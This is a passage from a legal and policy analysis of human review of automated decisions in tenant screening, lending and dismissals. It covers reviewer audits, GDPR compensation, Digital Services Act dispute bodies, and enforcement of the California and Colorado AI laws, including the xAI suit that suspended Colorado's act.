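A deployer can instead compare reviewers with each other. If its software assigns cases at random, the reviewers' results should be similar over a few hundred cases. Ho and colleagues describe two judges in the same Social Security hearing office, with the same population of claimants. One granted benefits in 89% of cases and the other in 19%. A gap that large is a good reason to look more closely, though Ho and colleagues do not treat inconsistency as proof of bad work, since some variation is inevitable when people exercise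 judgement. Such comparisons can also reveal discrimination, as in Wilson and colleagues' study of CV screening.

However, an office where every reviewer defers to the machine will look perfectly consistent. And if deployers let reviewers specialise, a reviewer's high reversal rate may only mean that they get the hardest files.

Publishing the results would put some pressure on deployers, but a single accuracy figure can badly mislead. The lender's decisions are correct 90% of the time with Reviewer B, who does nothing, and 94.2% of the time with Reviewer A, and a lender could advertise either number. To judge the reviewers, the public would need the machine's own error rate, the catch rate, the rate of false overrides and the deployer's definition of an error. For this reason, Ho and colleagues ask agencies to publish their exact criteria. They also ask agencies to keep those criteria as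 strict as they were, because reviewers under pressure to report good figures may relax them without any formal change.

A small deployer, such as a landlord that refuses ten tenants a year, has too few cases to produce a meaningful error rate. A regulator could pool results from many landlords that use the same screening firm. It would then learn something about the firm and about landlords in general, but very little about any one landlord.

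### Whether individual rights burden the wrong party

The argument against relying on individual rights is that they leave enforcement to the person least able to do it. She has to notice that something is wrong, find out what it was, and complain in time, while the deployer can wait. Marcus and colleagues see this throughout the US state courts, where most civil cases now set a bank, debt buyer, landlord or agency with a lawyer against someone without one. These defendants already have many formal rights but lack the ability to use them, so more rights of the same kind would not help much. Similarly, most patients never appeal a health insurer's refusal.

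Citron (2008) argues in *Technological Due Process* that automation weakens procedures that rely on people to argue their own case, and that a carefully structured system of quality control could partly replace those procedures.

One objection is that a good average doesn't help the person wrongly refused. In *Mathews*, the Court said that procedures should suit the general run of cases and not the rare exceptions, but a tenant with a stranger's eviction on her file is a rare exception. Suppose her landlord audits 50 of 1,000 refusals, finds three that were wrong and corrects them. At that rate, about 57 wrong refusals remain among the other 950. The landlord may train its staff better as a result, but that helps next year's tenants and not those 57, who have already had to move.

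This reply is right, but it shows only that quality control is not enough. Individual rights would also leave most of the 57 without a home, because most of them would never use those rights. An audit can do more for them if the landlord uses its results to reopen cases. The ICO advises organisations to have a process for re-reviewing or overturning decisions if, for example, one reviewer has gone wrong. If an audit shows that an employee confirmed every refusal in March without opening a file, the landlord can list the tenants concerned, have someone else read their files and write to those whose refusals were wrong, without any of them having to ask.

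The audit could also help those who do complain. A tenant who learns that her reviewer missed nine of ten planted errors has a good argument for a fresh review, even if nothing in her own file proves that he was careless. Deployers will see this as a reason not to collect evidence against themselves, so testing would probably have to be compulsory. The veterans' board shows that someone outside should also check how the deployer counts its errors. Ames and colleagues similarly recommend a mixture of outside intervention, oversight by the people affected and internal management for agencies.

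In a 1975 lecture, the US federal judge Henry Friendly suggested another way to lighten the individual's burden. He proposed that in some kinds of mass decision-making, the person deciding should investigate the facts herself instead of waiting for the parties to present them. He expected this to protect people better than a formal contest. In the tenant's case, an employee who saw an eviction that did not fit the tenant's six years of prompt payment would telephone the court without being asked. This takes more time per case than an audit, but it helps the tenant before she loses the flat.

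### A fresh decision or a reversal

When a review has failed, the first remedy to consider is a fresh decision by someone else. This suits cases in which nobody yet knows the right answer. Paul, the applicant whose file nobody opened, would be refused again after a proper reading. Reversing his refusal automatically would punish the lender, but it would also give him a loan he could not repay. Reversal is better once the evidence shows what the right answer is, as it does for a tenant who can prove that the eviction was someone else's.

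A fresh decision can also require another long wait. According to SIEPR, a veteran's disputed claim took an average of seven years to resolve. The inspector general estimated that 7% of the cases the Veterans Benefits Administration counted as resolved in one quarter of 2016 had ended because the veteran died.

If the deployer cannot show that anyone properly reviewed a decision to take away something a person already has, such as a benefit or tenancy, the person could keep it until someone does. The deployer would then bear any losses from the delay. This remedy would not work for a new loan or job, where there is nothing to continue.

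### Compensation under the GDPR

Often it is too late for either remedy, because the landlord has let the flat to someone else. In the EU, Article 82 of the GDPR gives a right to compensation to anyone who suffers damage, financial or otherwise, because an organisation broke the regulation. In a 2023 case about the Austrian postal service (C-300/21), the Court of Justice held that a claimant has to prove that she suffered damage and that the breach caused it, though the damage does not have to be serious.

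Suppose the tenant lives in Amsterdam, and the landlord broke Article 22 because the employee clicked without opening her report. She now pays €300 a month more for a similar flat. To recover the difference, she would have to show that a proper review would have saved her lease. Figures from many cases could help her show this. If careful reviewers catch 60% of such mix-ups, she would probably have kept the flat. If they catch only 31%, a court that asks what was more likely than not would reject her claim. Some national courts compensate people for a lost chance, and might award her 31% of the extra rent.

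Paul's claim would be even weaker. A proper review would also have refused him, so he could seek compensation only for harm such as distress, and he would have to prove he suffered it.

If the employee read the report and was merely careless, Article 22 probably does not apply. The tenant might still rely on the GDPR's requirement to keep personal data accurate, which applies whether or not a human took part. Her best claim may then be against the screening firm that attached the eviction to her name.

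In a 2024 case about a German legal database company (C-741/21), the Court of Justice held that an organisation cannot avoid paying compensation just by pointing to a mistake by someone acting under its authority. A landlord therefore could not escape liability in this kind of claim just by blaming its reviewer. But the compensation covers only the person's loss and does not punish the company, so many claims are too small to be worth a lawsuit.

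### Out-of-court dispute bodies

The EU has a cheaper route for users of online platforms. Under Article 21 of the Digital Services Act, if a platform removes a user's post or closes their account, the user can take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The user pays little or nothing, and the platform usually bears the cost.

European Commission figures for the first half of 2025 cover more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. As with insurance appeals, this figure is not the error rate for all decisions. Some reversals also give no evidence about the quality of the original review, because Appeals Centre Europe, one of the larger bodies, decides for the user by default if the platform does not hand over the content in question.

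Still, a platform should have to explain why an outside body overturns half of the decisions it reviews, and the disputes give regulators evidence that no single user could collect. These bodies hear only a tiny fraction of the millions of decisions that platforms make, so they can correct very few errors directly.

Their decisions are also not binding, so a shop owner could win her case and find her account still closed. By contrast, a decision by the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service binds the bank if the customer accepts it. Tenants in the US have nothing similar for screening decisions.

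### Who can enforce the new US laws

California's No Robo Bosses Act (SB 947) requires a human to corroborate some dismissals, but a worker whose employer skips this step cannot get damages for lost wages or emotional distress. According to the National Law Review, the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors are mainly responsible for enforcing the act. Workers can sue on the state's behalf under its Private Attorneys General Act for a civil penalty of $500 per violation. They can also ask for punitive damages, legal fees and an order that the employer comply.

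Suppose an employer dismisses a driver because of complaints that were about a colleague, and the driver loses three months' pay at $4,000 a month, or $12,000. Under PAGA's usual rules, the state keeps 65% of the penalty, so workers would get $175 of the $500. A proposed federal No Robot Bosses Act would let people sue for their actual losses or for up to $20,000 per violation, rising to $40,000 if wilful or repeated. The National Law Review describes the bill as unlikely to advance.

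Colorado relies on its attorney general for enforcement, which suits the problem in principle because a public enforcer can demand records from hundreds of cases and find patterns that a single tenant cannot.

However, the summary of the original bill in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) describes a grace period. Before suing a company, the attorney general must give it 60 days to correct the violation, if correction is possible. A landlord caught doing only nominal reviews could start doing real ones within the 60 days and perhaps pay nothing. A company that has no time left to correct its violation faces a greater threat. Penalties could reach $20,000 per violation under the 2024 law that the act replaced, according to Baker Botts' *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (2026). The maximum is probably the same now, because the state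 enforces both laws through its general consumer protection law.

For the moment, the attorney general cannot enforce the act. In April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the 2024 law, arguing that it would force xAI to change what its chatbot Grok says, reached business done outside Colorado, was too vague, and treated people unequally by exempting efforts to increase diversity. The US Justice Department joined the case. On 27 April, a magistrate judge suspended enforcement at the request of both xAI and the state, according to Colorado Politics' *Colorado's unprecedented AI law can't be enforced yet, judge rules* (2026).

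The legislature replaced the law two and a half weeks later, but the suspension covers the replacement too. xAI has 28 days to file a new motion. If that period runs from the adoption of the rules on 19 November, the deadline is 17 December. It could be later, because Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) describes the 28 days as starting when the attorney general issues final regulations, and the adopted rules still have to be published. At the end of November, Moore & Van Allen did not know whether xAI would file.

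xAI may find the new act harder to attack. The 2024 law required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and several of the company's objections were about that duty. As Byte Back explains, the new one is narrower and mostly concerns transparency and disclosure. None of the original objections was about human review, but the suspension holds up that part of the act along with the rest.

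If a landlord in Denver refuses to renew a lease in January 2027, once the act is in effect, the tenant can ask for a second review and the landlord will be legally required to respond. If the landlord ignores her while the suspension lasts, she cannot sue under the act, and the attorney general cannot yet take action on her behalf.
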